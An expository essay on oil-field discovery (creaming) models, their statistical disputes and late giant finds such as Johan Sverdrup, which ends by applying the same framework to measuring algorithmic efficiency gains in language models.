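Barouch and Kaufman assumed that the sizes of the fields in the pool are a sample from a lognormal distribution. The unknowns are then the mean and standard deviation σ of the logarithm of field size, and the number of fields in the pool. For any choice of these three numbers, the formula from the previous section gives the probability density of the observed finds in the order they were made. The maximum likelihood estimate is the choice that makes this density highest. Barouch and Kaufman applied this method to North Sea and Canadian records, and Lee and Wang applied it to many plays in western Canada.

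The calculation averages over every value of t that could have produced the record, so t doesn't need to be estimated separately. Tarach shows how this works when the analyst starts with a prior guess at the number of fields. If the guess is 60, and a quarter of fields should still be unfound at effort t, the number left follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 15. It could easily be 11 or 19, and uncertainty about t adds to that spread.

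This method can assign a probability to a field larger than any yet found, but that probability depends heavily on the assumed tail, as Kaufman, Runggaldier and Livne's North Sea study shows. Ten discoveries from one play gave maximum likelihood estimates of 5.78 for the average logarithm of size, in millions of barrels, and 6.38 for its variance. These figures imply a median field of about 320 million barrels and a mean of nearly 8 billion. About one field in eleven would hold more than 10 billion barrels.

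Ten fields are too few to support such a claim. For the rest of their calculations, Kaufman and colleagues replaced the fitted curve with what they called a crude approximation, in which every field holds 100, 450 or 1,500 million barrels. This made the computation manageable and removed the enormous fields.

Wang and Nair showed how to estimate the shape of the size distribution from the data, without assuming it is lognormal. But their method puts all the probability on sizes that explorers have already observed, so, like the weights, it can't account for fields of other sizes. Their worked example, a play in central Alberta, had 23 discoveries.

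### Forecasts without a finite pool

The methods above all explain shrinking finds by depletion. Meisner and Demirmen's model leaves out depletion and instead uses an exponent that falls as drilling continues. The Australian Bureau of Mineral Resources built its assessments on that model, and Lillestøl and Sinding-Larsen (2017) developed a similar one for the Norwegian shelf. Their model treats discoveries as independent draws from an unlimited lognormal population, with a bias towards large fields that fades as the region matures. *Creaming*, a Bayesian follow-up, has the bias decay exponentially and reports a good fit to the available data. It produces a probability distribution for the size of future finds, whereas a simple fit would give a single curve.

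If field sizes are lognormal and the exponent is β, the median find is e^(βσ²) times the population median. With σ = 2 and an exponent that starts at 1 and halves every 30 discoveries, this multiple is about 55 for the first find, 7.4 after 30 discoveries and 2.7 after 60. An analyst could easily mistake this decline, which comes from the falling exponent, for a pool running out.

The difference appears later in the search, once the exponent is close to zero. Finds are then ordinary draws from the original population, and about one in 44 is still at least as large as a typical first find, however long the search continues.

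For oil, the finite pool is surely nearer the truth, since a play covers a limited area. Lillestøl and Sinding-Larsen wanted useful predictions and did not offer their model as the best account of how explorers behave. It probably works well over the next few dozen finds, but extended literally to several hundred, it would predict more giant fields than the play could hold.

### The dispute over the shape of the distribution

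How many fields remain, and how large they might be, depends a good deal on whether field sizes are lognormal. In a lognormal pool, the number of fields per size class peaks at a middle size and falls on both sides. The main alternative is a J-shaped distribution, in which the count keeps rising down to the smallest fields. Schuenemeyer and Drew's constant factor gives a J shape, as does the Pareto distribution, a power law in which the number of fields above any given size falls by the same factor each time that size doubles.

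The early evidence for the lognormal was weak. Most studies in the 1960s compared it with the sizes of the fields found so far, usually fewer than 100, and ignored that explorers find large fields first. Kaufman and colleagues simulated discoveries from a lognormal pool in 1975 and found that the sizes of the discovered fields were not lognormal, even after explorers had found a substantial share of the pool. A good lognormal fit to an incomplete record is therefore, if anything, weak evidence against a lognormal pool.

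Attanasi and Drew (1985), in *Lognormal field size distributions as a consequence of economic truncation*, attribute the good fits to companies leaving out fields that don't pay. If the true distribution is J-shaped, these omissions make the count rise and then fall as sizes get smaller, much as in a lognormal distribution. On this view, the drop at the small end reflects oil prices and costs and has little to do with geology.

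Davis and Chang tried to avoid truncation by using only moderate and large fields. They fitted the upper part of both distributions and rejected the Pareto, which they called "wildly optimistic" because it predicted far too many large fields. Schuenemeyer, Drew and two colleagues replied that this ignored the drilling record. In the Permian Basin, explorers had kept finding small fields at a steady rate, and the most common size of find had fallen over time, as it would if the distribution were J-shaped. Davis and Chang answered that the Permian was a poor test because companies had opened up its deeper layers while the shallow ones were already maturing.

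Both sides had a point, and more data of the same kind would not have helped much. Suppose a lognormal pool with σ = 2 contains 100 fields, and companies reliably report only the 50 that are larger than the median. An analyst could fit a Pareto distribution to those 50 with the same average logarithm of size. The two distributions would predict these numbers of large fields among the 50:

| Size compared with the cutoff | Lognormal | Pareto |
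|---|---|---|
| More than 7.4 times | 16 | 14 |
| More than 55 times | 2.3 | 4.1 |
| More than 400 times | 0.1 | 1.2 |

A difference of two fields in any row could be chance, but the Pareto distribution predicts nearly nine times as many fields in the top category, the one that matters for late giants. This illustrates Prokhorov's result that such distributions can hardly be told apart with samples of under 100. Telling them apart is even harder when larger fields tend to be found first, because the 50 fields would not be a random sample.

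Some later proposals avoid choosing. Bettini and Harbaugh, in *New Statistical Model for Sizes of Undiscovered Oil and Gas Fields*, use a lognormal above a cutoff and treat the smaller fields as a separate, poorly known population. Sinding-Larsen, Lillestøl and Hood (2012), in *Distributions with Beta properties as a model for the parent size distribution*, used beta distributions to simulate the discovery history of the Gulf of Mexico shelf. The simulated discoveries closely matched the real ones, but lognormal curves could also approximate them at each stage. They concluded that we can't infer the shape of the original size distribution from the sizes of past discoveries.

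Kaufman thinks the lognormal might come more from classification than from the rocks. In 1981 Brown and Saunders proved that sorting objects by more and more characteristics can by itself produce a lognormal distribution. Geologists do much the same when they define plays by age, source rock, type of trap and so on. If that is why the lognormal works, it is a reasonable working assumption for a well-defined play, but there is little reason to trust it in the extreme tail.

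### Official forecasts and the matching of ranks

Government agencies had to publish numbers while this was unresolved. For its 1989 assessment, the US Geological Survey adopted the truncated shifted Pareto, a J-shaped distribution with an upper limit on field size. *Truncated shifted pareto distribution in assessing size distribution of oil and gas* recommends it for its simple formula and flexible upper tail. Geologists looked at curves fitted to the first, second and last thirds of a play's discoveries and chose a curve for the undiscovered fields. Reviewers for the National Academy of Sciences objected that the Survey had checked the approach against only one very mature play. The assessment cut the average estimate of undiscovered American oil by about 33% compared with 1981, and of gas by about 41%. Some industry experts and state geologists disputed these cuts.

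The Geological Survey of Canada used Lee and Wang's maximum likelihood estimates and added a step. Its system, PETRIMES, first calculates a probable range of sizes for the largest field in the play, the second largest and so on. It then assigns each discovery to the rank whose range it fits best. Suppose the two largest finds, of 100 and 80 million barrels, best match ranks 1 and 2, and the next, of 40 million, best matches rank 4. If these matches are right, the third-largest field is still undiscovered and holds between 40 and 80 million barrels. The US Department of the Interior's system, GRASP, uses the same procedure.

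Schuenemeyer and colleagues argue that much of the forecasts' apparent precision is false. The first step assumes size-biased sampling, but the matching step does not. In the example, at t = 0.05, explorers would have had a 0.018 chance of missing a third-ranked field of 80 million barrels and a 0.135 chance of missing one of 40 million. If a third-ranked field is undiscovered, it is therefore more likely to be near the bottom of the range, but the matching rule doesn't account for this.

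The ranks are also guesses. The field of 40 million barrels could be the third largest, if no larger field is missing from the list, or the fifth, if two are. The system then treats the assigned ranks as known, and Schuenemeyer and colleagues found that forecasts made this way understate the uncertainty about the total volume left. The effect is most serious at the top of the list, because giving rank 1 to the largest find so far assumes that no larger field remains undiscovered, however short the record.

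## Checking forecasts against large fields found late

A creaming forecast is easy to test if the record is long enough. The analyst fits the model to the early part, predicts the rest, and compares the prediction with what explorers later found. The analyst supplies the actual number of later wildcats, because the model relates finds to drilling and doesn't predict how much companies choose to drill. Comparing each size class separately is best, since a forecast with too many small fields and too few large ones can still get the total right.

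### Predicting the later part of a record

Drew and colleagues tested their Denver basin forecasts this way. They used the first 3,638 exploratory wells to forecast what the next 7,929 would find, and the forecast was close in most of the six size classes. They estimated that 13 fields of 2 to 4 million barrels were still undiscovered at the end of 1957, and they expected drilling over the next twelve years to find 10 or 11 of them, holding about 30 million barrels in total.

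The Denver test was fairly easy. The basin has a single major producing layer, so there was little risk of mixing plays, and Drew and colleagues already had the whole record when they designed the method. The largest fields in the forecast held about 33 million barrels, a fifteenth of the minimum for a giant. The one surprise came in 1969, when the Union Pacific Railroad released about 4,400 square miles of almost unexplored land. Drew and colleagues thought this might have made their forecast to 1974 slightly too low. Until the release, the chance of finding a field on that land had depended on the railroad, whatever the field's size.

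A forecast for the Gulf of Mexico did less well. Drew and Schuenemeyer (1992), in *A petroleum discovery-rate forecast revisited*, went back to a 1980 forecast for an area of about 123,000 square kilometres and compared it with the results of 1,820 wildcats from 1977 to 1985:

| | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Number of fields | 217 | 238 |
| Total volume (barrels of oil equivalent) | 1.78 billion | 3.57 billion |
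| Average field | 8.2 million | 15.0 million |

The forecast number of fields was off by only a tenth, but the forecast volume was off by a factor of two. Drew and Schuenemeyer mainly blame the growth of size estimates after discovery, which made the forecast fields too small. To a lesser extent, they blame the low gas prices of earlier decades, which had kept many small gas fields out of production. The true gap is probably wider than the table shows, because size estimates for the newer fields had also had little time to grow by the 1988 check.

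Official assessments can also be too high. Klett, Gautier and Ahlbrandt (2005), in *An evaluation of the U.S. Geological Survey World Petroleum Assessment 2000*, checked the Survey's worldwide estimates after eight years, or 27% of the period they covered. Companies had found only 11% of the estimated undiscovered oil and 10% of the estimated undiscovered gas. If drilling had been steady and large fields came first, they should have found more than 27%. The estimates may have been too high, or companies may have drilled too little, and comparing discoveries with elapsed time can't show which. Over the same years, growth in known fields added three times as much oil to world reserves as new discoveries did.

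### Johan Sverdrup

Even a forecast with an accurate total may be of little use in judging whether one very large field remains undiscovered. Norway's creaming curve flattened sharply after 1986, when the price of oil fell to $10 a barrel. GEO ExPro's *Small is also beautiful*, a 2013 magazine article, identifies only two large steps in the curve after that, one from the Ormen Lange gas field in the 1990s and one from Johan Sverdrup.

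Johan Sverdrup lies on the Utsira High, a raised block of rock under the North Sea. Norway awarded the area to Esso in its first licensing round, in 1965, and several companies drilled there over the following decades. In 1976 a Norsk Hydro well missed the field by 400 metres but passed through excellent sandstone, a finding that helped geologists at Lundin, a Swedish company, identify the target more than thirty years later. According to Oilfield Technology's *Johan Sverdrup*, explorers found the field only after wells further west had shown that oil had reached that part of the Utsira High. Lundin struck oil in September 2010. The next year Statoil, Norway's state-controlled oil company, drilled what looked like a separate structure and found that it belonged to the same field.

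At first the find looked medium-sized. By 2014 the companies estimated it at 370 million standard cubic metres of oil equivalent, or about 2.3 billion barrels, which made it the fifth-largest field in Norway. When production began in 2019, the consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated reserves at around 2.7 billion barrels, more than five times the minimum for a giant. The field now supplies about a third of Norway's oil, according to *Johan Sverdrup*, Norwegian Petroleum's official page on the field.

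How surprising should this have been? Suppose that by 2010 explorers had found three quarters of the 100-million-barrel fields in the same pool. A field 27 times as large would then still be undiscovered with chance

0.25^(27^β)

This probability is effectively zero for a discoverability exponent β of 1, about 1 in 1,300 for 0.5, and about 1 in 24 for 0.25. On these assumptions, anyone who believed the exponent was near 1 would have ruled the field out.

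The result is very different if we assume random drilling. The field covers about 200 square kilometres, and the Norwegian part of the North Sea covers roughly 140,000. Oil & Gas Journal's *NPD sees optimism on Norwegian Continental Shelf* (2013) counts 615 wildcats there since 1965. If companies had drilled 600 wells at random locations, the chance that they all missed the field would have been e^(−600 × 200 ÷ 140,000), or about 0.42.

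Johan Sverdrup is therefore a great surprise only if we assume that explorers aim well at large fields. They decide where to drill using theories about where oil could have gone, and for decades they avoided this part of the Utsira High because of those theories. A more realistic rule would multiply size^β by a second factor for how promising geologists think a location is. That factor can be close to zero for a very large field and then rise within a few years.

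The mix of companies exploring also mattered. Between 2000 and 2005 Norway made it easier for new companies to enter. It began refunding 78% of the exploration costs of firms with no taxable income, and offered licences in mature areas every year. Lundin held one of these licences. The Norwegian Offshore Directorate's *Exploration*, a 2026 report by the state agency for oil and gas, credits these reforms with contributing to the large discoveries that followed, including Johan Sverdrup. The agency also warns in *Backdrop* that with fewer companies left, geologists' assessments of an area may vary less, reducing the chance of finding large new fields.

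### Norway's growing total

Official estimates of Norway's total resources include oil and gas already produced and an allowance for undiscovered fields. The total rose by more than 40% between 1990 and 2017. By then, according to World Oil's *Norwegian Petroleum Directorate releases 2017 resource report*, companies had proved more oil and gas than the entire 1990 estimate. An analyst who treated the 1990 estimate as the final total would have expected exploration to be over by 2017.

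New fields account for only part of the rise. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate's *Development of the NPD's resource estimate* attributes the biggest increases of the 1990s to Ekofisk and Troll, two fields that companies already knew about. Water injection and extra wells have more than tripled the expected recovery from Ekofisk since the first development plan, and Troll's oil reserves are four times what the companies assumed when they decided to develop it. New fields contributed more after 2003, accounting for about 70% of the growth.

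In 2003 the agency now called the Norwegian Offshore Directorate cut the total by about 1 billion standard cubic metres, to 12.8 billion. It had risen to about 14.3 billion in the 2017 report, according to NewsInEnglish.no, and to around 16 billion, or 100 billion barrels, by the end of 2025.

The estimate of undiscovered resources is more informative. In 2010 the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate cut it from 3.3 to 2.6 billion cubic metres, partly because 400 million cubic metres had been discovered since 2006 and partly because exploration had been disappointing. Lundin found Johan Sverdrup the same year, and that field alone turned out to equal about a seventh of the new estimate. By 2013 the estimate was back up to 2.98 billion, mainly because the agency had added two areas it had left out before. It had hardly changed by 2016, although companies had made 57 discoveries in the meantime,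 according to Offshore Engineer's *NPD*. The Norwegian Offshore Directorate's *Undiscovered resources* gives a figure of 3.91 billion for 2020.

In a pool of known size, each discovery reduces the undiscovered volume by the size of that discovery. In Norway the estimated undiscovered volume stayed level or rose, because geologists kept changing which rocks they counted and how much oil they expected from them. The rocks did not change, so the Norwegian record is not evidence against a finite pool. It shows that an estimate of the pool's size can be badly wrong even after decades of drilling.

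### Smaller finds as a choice

The average discovery off Norway has become clearly smaller, as the creaming model would predict. But in its 2026 report, the Norwegian Offshore Directorate attributes the decline only partly to depletion, and also to where companies have chosen to drill.

Oil prices fell steeply in 2014 and 2015, and exploration investment halved. Shareholders wanted lower costs and steadier cash flow, so companies turned to targets near existing platforms and pipelines. The geology there is better known, and a small field can be worth developing if it can use that equipment. In 2025 companies made 21 discoveries with a combined 67 million cubic metres, an average of about 20 million barrels each. The largest was in the old Frigg area, one of the most thoroughly mapped parts of the shelf, where two gas fields had shut down more than twenty years earlier.

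For example, a region might have two equal gamma pools with a = 1 and β = 1, one near the pipelines and one far away. Companies explore both until half the fields in each are left, when the average find equals the original pool mean. They then drill only the near pool, until a tenth of its fields are left and the average find is a fifth of the mean. An analyst who treats the region as one pool would conclude that a tenth of all the fields and 1% of the oil remain. In fact, 30% of the fields and 13% of the oil remain. Most of that oil is in the far pool, where the expected size of the next find still equals the original pool mean.

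An analyst could distinguish the two explanations by fitting the model to near and remote wells separately. If remote finds have stayed large while near ones have shrunk, much of the overall decline comes from strategy. There is some evidence of this in the Barents Sea, in the far north, where companies found Johan Castberg and Wisting between 2011 and 2013. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate expected more than 300 million barrels of oil from each. But few companies drill in remote areas, so the comparison rests on a handful of fields.

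The Directorate doesn't estimate how much of the decline each cause explains. It also wants companies to drill more in remote areas, so its explanation calls for some caution. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and shrinking finds are weak evidence of depletion unless the analyst knows that companies kept searching in the same way. Researchers who prefer small, safe improvements to known methods could produce the same pattern in a record of ideas.

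### When a new play opens

The basic creaming pattern holds up well for most regions. Drew, Grender and Turner plotted the records of 35 geological provinces in the United States in *Atlas of Discovery Rate Profiles Showing Oil and Gas Discovery Rates*. On the Chautauqua platform, fewer than 2,000 wildcats had found more than 7 billion barrels of oil equivalent by 1930. Another 11,500 wildcats, up to 1975, found about 1 billion, roughly one-fortieth as much per well. In the Illinois basin, the first 500 wildcats found most of the oil, and the next 15,000 or more found mainly small fields.

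The exceptions were mostly provinces where companies had opened several plays at different times. In the Gulf of Mexico, four rich structures in shallow water near the shore produced a high early yield, which then fell. After about 3,000 wildcats, the yield jumped from less than 2 million barrels of oil equivalent per well to nearly 8 million. The new finds were in the Pleistocene trend, a band of geologically young rocks where companies made major gas discoveries in the early 1970s. The trend added more than 6 billion barrels of oil equivalent, about a fifth of all the oil and gas found in the region by the mid-1970s. Drew, Grender and Turner explain that companies had explored the Gulf in stages, depending largely on water depth.

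Almost all the fields in the Pleistocene trend held between 6 and 97 million barrels. None of those was a giant, or big enough to cause a large late jump in the curve of a province whose early fields were much larger. A region's curve can therefore turn sharply upward because many medium-sized fields become available at once.

The new fields off Brazil were themselves very large. *Emerging Trends From 114 Giant Oil and Gas Fields* (2019), a conference abstract, counts 16 giant oil fields found between 2008 and 2017 beneath the salt of the Campos and Santos basins. Even if each were only the minimum size for a giant, together they would contain 8 billion barrels. To find these fields, companies first needed rigs that could drill through deep water and thick salt, and seismic methods that could produce a usable image of the rock below. Off Norway, layers of volcanic basalt make imaging similarly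 difficult. According to the Norwegian Offshore Directorate, basalt scatters and absorbs so much seismic energy that very little signal returns from underneath.

Until companies could see and drill beneath the Brazilian salt, a field's size there did not affect its chance of discovery. After that, the largest fields were again the easiest to find. The creaming model therefore implies that a large late jump in the curve is most likely just after a new play opens.

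Explorers sometimes drill through a large field before anyone recognizes it. At Cedar Hills, in the Rocky Mountain region of the United States, several wells had produced from a porous layer without making money. Horizontal wells, which run along the layer instead of crossing it, made the layer profitable. Oil & Gas Journal's *US Rockies 'discoveries'* reports that 626 of 669 such wells were productive and that companies expected more than 130 million barrels. In the dart game, several darts had already hit this target, but nobody had counted it as a discovery.

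### Giants worldwide

The world as a whole is the largest possible mixture of plays, and its record has declined much more slowly than that of a typical province. Oil & Gas Journal's *Giant fields likely to supply 40%+ of world’s oil and gas* (2007) lists 938 giants found by 2006, of which 555 were oil fields and 383 gas fields. Discoveries peaked in the 1960s and 1970s. *Emerging Trends* continues the count, with 80 new giants from 2008 to 2017 despite the 114 in its title:

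| Period | Giants found worldwide |
|---|---|
| 1970s | more than 100 |
| 1980s and 1990s | no more than 100 in either decade |
| 2000 to 2006 | 72 |
| 2008 to 2017 | 80 |
| 2018 to 2027 | 21 (forecast) |

The two lists don't match exactly, so small differences between rows mean little. The discovery rate fell from about ten a year in the early 2000s to eight a year in the decade to 2017, which isn't a steep decline for a search that had been going on for 150 years.

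Newly found giants have become smaller, though. Average size peaked among the giant oil fields found in the 1940s, at 4.67 billion barrels, and Ghawar accounted for nearly half of that average. The 80 giants found from 2008 to 2017 make up 7.5% of all known giants but hold only 4.9% of their volume, so their average size is about two thirds of the average for all known giants.

New plays and newly explored coasts supplied most of the recent giants. Besides the 16 off Brazil, companies found 12 gas giants off East Africa, two giants off Guyana, and eight oil giants in the Gulf of Mexico, many of them beneath salt. *Emerging Trends From 114 Giant Oil and Gas Fields* lists only five that filled gaps in known clusters elsewhere. One of the five is an oil field in the North Sea, presumably Johan Sverdrup, the most famous giant found late in a well-explored area. Such late finds were a small minority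 of the giants discovered that decade.

The forecast of 21 giants for 2018 to 2027 extends the declining trend in past discoveries. Twenty-one would be about a quarter of the previous decade's total, a far sharper fall than any in the table. The forecast implicitly assumes that companies will open few productive new plays.

### Why mixing plays misleads

In the alarm-clock version of the model, every field in a play has a clock that starts when exploration begins there, so the clocks haven't started in plays that companies can't yet reach. A regional record therefore combines plays at different stages of exploration, and the average size of new finds can rise when exploration begins in a new play.

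A new play can turn the regional curve upward even if it is no richer than the old one. Suppose the two plays are identical gamma pools with a = 1, β = 1 and a mean field size of 20 million barrels. When a tenth of the fields in the first play are left, the next find there averages 4 million barrels. If companies then open the second play, its first find averages 40 million, ten times as much, although both plays follow the model exactly.

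Kaufman credits Adelman and colleagues with showing in 1983 that merging plays can drastically bias the estimate of the discoverability exponent. In two small examples of this bias, one play has fields of 5, 10, 20 and 40 million barrels and the other has fields ten times as large. Explorers find every field in one play before they open the other, and the analyst chooses the exponent that makes the observed order most likely.

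| Order of discovery | Estimate for each play alone | Estimate for the merged record |
|---|---|---|
| 40, 20, 10, 5, then 400, 200, 100, 50 | very high | about −0.3 |
| 100, 400, 50, 200, then 10, 40, 5, 20 | about 0 | about 0.7 |

In the first example, explorers find the largest field first in both plays, but small fields appear slightly easier to find in the merged record. In the second, size makes almost no difference within either play, but large fields appear much easier to find in the merged record because the richer play opened first. The bias can go in either direction, so an analyst can't correct for it without knowing which play each field belongs to.

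Changes in prices and costs cause similar problems. Attanasi and Schuenemeyer (1989), in *Robustness of disaggregate oil and gas discovery forecasting models*, tested two families of models on the waters off Texas, where state and federal areas had different economics. The models descended from Arps and Roberts need a fairly regular sequence of discoveries, and they worked only with outside information about economic changes. Creaming models such as Meisner and Demirmen's captured the overall decline in field size, but they offered no easy way to correct for gaps in the record and appeared to understate the contribution of small fields.

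### What the model never claimed

A defender of the model can fairly reply that late finds in new plays are no evidence against it. Kaufman and colleagues modelled draws from a single play, and a list of the fields in one play contains no information about a play that nobody has thought of. Failing to predict a late giant counts against the model only if the giant belonged to the population of fields that the analyst had fitted.

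Some forecasters made claims about more than single plays. *The Evolution and Use of Discovery Process Models* (Drew and Schuenemeyer, 1993) applies its methods to whole basins and provinces as well. Drew, Grender and Turner concluded that few fields of roughly 100 million barrels or more remained in the Gulf Coast and Permian basins "even if new plays are developed". Companies have since made the Permian the most productive oil basin in the United States by fracturing its shale. But this is only partly a failure of the forecast, because oil in shale doesn't come in the separate fields that the model counts.

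If analysts can assign every late giant to a new play after the event, no discovery could ever count against the model. They need to draw each play's boundaries using only what explorers knew beforehand. By that standard, Johan Sverdrup probably belongs to the set of fields that earlier forecasters were trying to describe, rather than to a new play. Its oil is in Jurassic sandstone, as in many other North Sea fields, and the Norwegian Offshore Directorate gives it as an example of a large find in a well-known area.

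Even where the defence succeeds, the forecast that large finds are unlikely applies only to the plays already open, and only if companies keep searching in the same way. To forecast large finds across the whole region, the analyst also has to estimate how often new plays will open and how large their first fields will be.

By 2013, according to Oil & Gas Journal, Norwegian geologists had identified 73 plays, and discoveries had confirmed 40 of them, including 19 of 24 in the North Sea but only 10 of 27 in the Barents Sea. An analyst can estimate the probability that each of the other 33 contains oil and a likely range of field sizes. But the Norwegian Offshore Directorate says existing tools cannot quantify plays that nobody has yet conceived, because finding them depends more on new concepts than on further data. New research approaches would be the AI counterpart of these unconceived plays,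 and the largest late jumps might well come from them.

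## Building a discovery record for AI ideas

Petroleum analysts start with a list of fields, their sizes and the order of discovery. Nobody has compiled such a list for AI ideas. To draw a creaming curve for them, an analyst must decide what counts as one idea, how to measure its size and the search effort, and which ideas belong to the same play. Each decision can make new ideas appear to be getting smaller when they aren't, or hide a real decline.

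The most useful record so far covers language models, the AI systems that learn to predict the next word of a text. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) separately measured many of the main improvements to these models. They revised their figures in 2026.

### Why the sizes should be logarithms

Two oil fields of 100 and 50 million barrels hold 150 million barrels in total, but compute-efficiency gains multiply rather than add. If one idea halves the computation needed to reach a given performance and another cuts it to a tenth, the two together cut it to a twentieth.

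Suppose researchers find four ideas in a row, each of which halves the computation for a training run that originally took 1,000 units:

| Idea | Computation saved | Rise in the total gain | Doublings of efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 500 | 1 (from 1 to 2) | 1 |
| Second | 250 | 2 (from 2 to 4) | 1 |
| Third | 125 | 4 (from 4 to 8) | 1 |
| Fourth | 62.5 | 8 (from 8 to 16) | 1 |

The four ideas are equally good, but a curve of computation saved would flatten like that of a mature oil play, while a curve of the total gain would get steeper. The total-gain curve can also steepen even when each idea brings a smaller gain than the last. Successive gains of 8, 4 and 2 times take the total from 1 to 8, 32 and then 64, which are increases of 7, 24 and 32.

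Efficiency gains multiply, but their logarithms add, so we can add up the logarithms on a creaming curve as we would barrels of oil. A base-2 logarithm counts doublings of efficiency, so an eightfold gain is three doublings and a 1.2-fold gain is about a quarter of one.

Measuring gains in doublings also makes ideas look less unequal. A 64-fold gain is 32 times as large as a 2-fold gain, but it is only six times as many doublings. An analyst who estimates a discoverability exponent in one unit therefore can't use it for the other.

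### The 22,000-fold estimate

Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain a total that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) had estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. Ho and colleagues collected results from 231 models and measured performance by loss, which is lower the better a model predicts the next word. Loss depends on the amount of training text and on the number of parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside a model. Ho and colleagues assumed that better methods have the same effect as multiplying both quantities by factors that grow exponentially over time, and they looked for the growth rates that best fitted the results.

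Ho and colleagues found that the computation needed to reach a given loss had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Extending that rate from 2014 to 2023 gives a gain of about 22,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues describe the period as 2012 to 2023. Ho and colleagues called this extrapolation naive, and their data show no gain close to 22,000-fold.

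A total like this can't show whether ideas are getting smaller, because the method assumes a constant rate of progress. Ho and colleagues did test for a single change in that rate, trying several dates between 2016 and 2020. Progress looked faster after each date, usually only slightly, but they had too little data to rule out a modest slowdown.

The estimated rate of algorithmic progress may also be wrong. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, notes that laboratories choose how much data to use after seeing how good their methods are. Those with better methods may use less data, which makes extra data seem less helpful than it is. The statistical model then attributes too much of the improvement to the passage of time. Controlled experiments put the exponent linking loss to data at about 0.37, while the fit by Ho and colleagues gives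 about 0.04. Whitfill says that, on a first pass, this would mean Ho and colleagues had overstated the rate of progress about ninefold.

At a ninth of the rate, the 22,000-fold gain would shrink to about 3-fold. That is surely too low, since Gundlach and colleagues measured a larger gain from the Transformer alone. Whitfill also notes that other differences between the studies could explain the gap, and that the bias could be in the opposite direction. Still, the calculation shows that the data constrain the total only weakly.

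### Measuring the ideas separately

In an ablation experiment, researchers remove one component of a system, or replace it with an older one, and measure how much worse the system gets. Gundlach and colleagues did this with a small language model of 3.6 million parameters. For each change, they compared how much computation the model needed to reach the same loss.

Every gain was below 2. The largest, 1.87, came from moving normalization from after each layer's main operation to before it. Normalization keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range. Different schedules for adjusting the speed of learning changed efficiency by less than 5%.

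The gains were also smaller in combination. Four changes separate the modern model from one in the style of 2017, and multiplying their individual gains predicts a factor of 3.55. When Gundlach and colleagues made all four changes at once, they measured 1.33, or 0.4 doublings instead of 1.8. Another way of reading the training results gives a combined gain of 2.7, so the size of the shortfall is uncertain. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than in the Model T because nothing else fits it. A record built from separate ablations would therefore exaggerate the small refinements, which could hide a decline after a large early idea. Oil analysts rarely have this problem, because the amount of oil in one field doesn't usually depend on which other fields companies have found.

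These small ideas, together with published estimates for methods that Gundlach and colleagues could not test, account for less than a 100-fold gain in small models, far short of 22,000-fold. The researchers argue that most of the rest came from two ideas whose gains grow with the amount of computation.

The first is the Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. Before then, leading language models were usually LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read a text one word at a time and keep a running memory. The Transformer lets each word draw directly on the other words in the passage, and during training it can process a whole passage at once.

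Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds of model at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. Part of the loss is unavoidable, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Each tenfold increase in computation cut the avoidable part by about 19% for Transformers and 14% for LSTMs. In symbols, the avoidable loss fell as C^(−0.093) for Transformers and C^(−0.067) for LSTMs, where C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. To match a Transformer trained with C operations, an LSTM needs a number proportional to

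C^(0.093/0.067) = C^1.39

so the Transformer's advantage grows roughly as C^0.39. Ten times the computation makes the advantage about 2.4 times as large.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) reports that the first version of the paper found an advantage of about 6-fold at 10^15 operations and 28-fold at 10^17, with an extrapolated 91-fold at the scale of 2017. The paper's revised version gives 7.9-fold and 29-fold at two levels of performance, and about 77-fold at the 2017 scale.

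The second idea corrected a mistake about how to divide extra computation between more parameters and more training text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of it for parameters. Under their rule, a model trained with 100 times the computation would have about 29 times the parameters but only 3.5 times the text. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed in 2022 that the two should grow about equally, by roughly ten times each in this case, and used that principle to train a model called Chinchilla.

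Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain from Hoffmann's formula for loss, without new training runs. Their equation gives a gain of about 1.2 at 10^20 operations, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 and 18 at 10^24. They assume that developers followed the 2020 advice, but accept that this is unclear for many models. A developer who had ignored the advice would have gained little from the correction.

For the scale of 2023, which they put at 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the revised version breaks the total down like this:

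| Source of the gain | Gain | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 8.5 |
| Chinchilla correction | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| Everything else they included | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Total | about 3,360 | 11.7 |

The first two rows contain 88% of the doublings. In the first version, the share was 91%. MIT FutureTech, which did the work, calculated that earlier figure for about 2 × 10^23 operations, the level the trend among notable AI models had reached by 2025.

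### Choosing a scale for the comparison

A field holds a certain amount of recoverable oil, even if estimates of it change. But the Transformer's gain varies with the amount of computation, so an analyst has to choose the amount at which to measure it.

One option is to measure each idea at the scale of its own time. The Transformer then counts as a 77-fold gain, or 6.3 doublings, and the Chinchilla correction as about 1.9 doublings. Another option is to measure both at the scale of 2023. The Transformer then rises to 8.5 doublings while the correction stays about the same, so the drop from the first idea to the second is steeper. Oil analysts do something similar when they credit a field's latest estimate to its original discovery. But the extra oil was always there, whereas the Transformer was less useful at the scale of 2017. This difference also makes it harder to think of ideas as a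 fixed pool.

Ignoring scale altogether can make one old idea look like a stream of new ones. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes imagines that laboratories switch to Transformers in 2018 and then only make them larger until 2025. If the Transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows tenfold in that time, the method used by Ho and colleagues records a further tenfold improvement in algorithms, although nobody has discovered anything. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar effect when they compared increasingly large models with different baselines. Efficiency rose by 63% a year against LSTMs but did not rise against ordinary Transformers. On a creaming curve, all of that growth belongs to the discovery of the Transformer in 2017.

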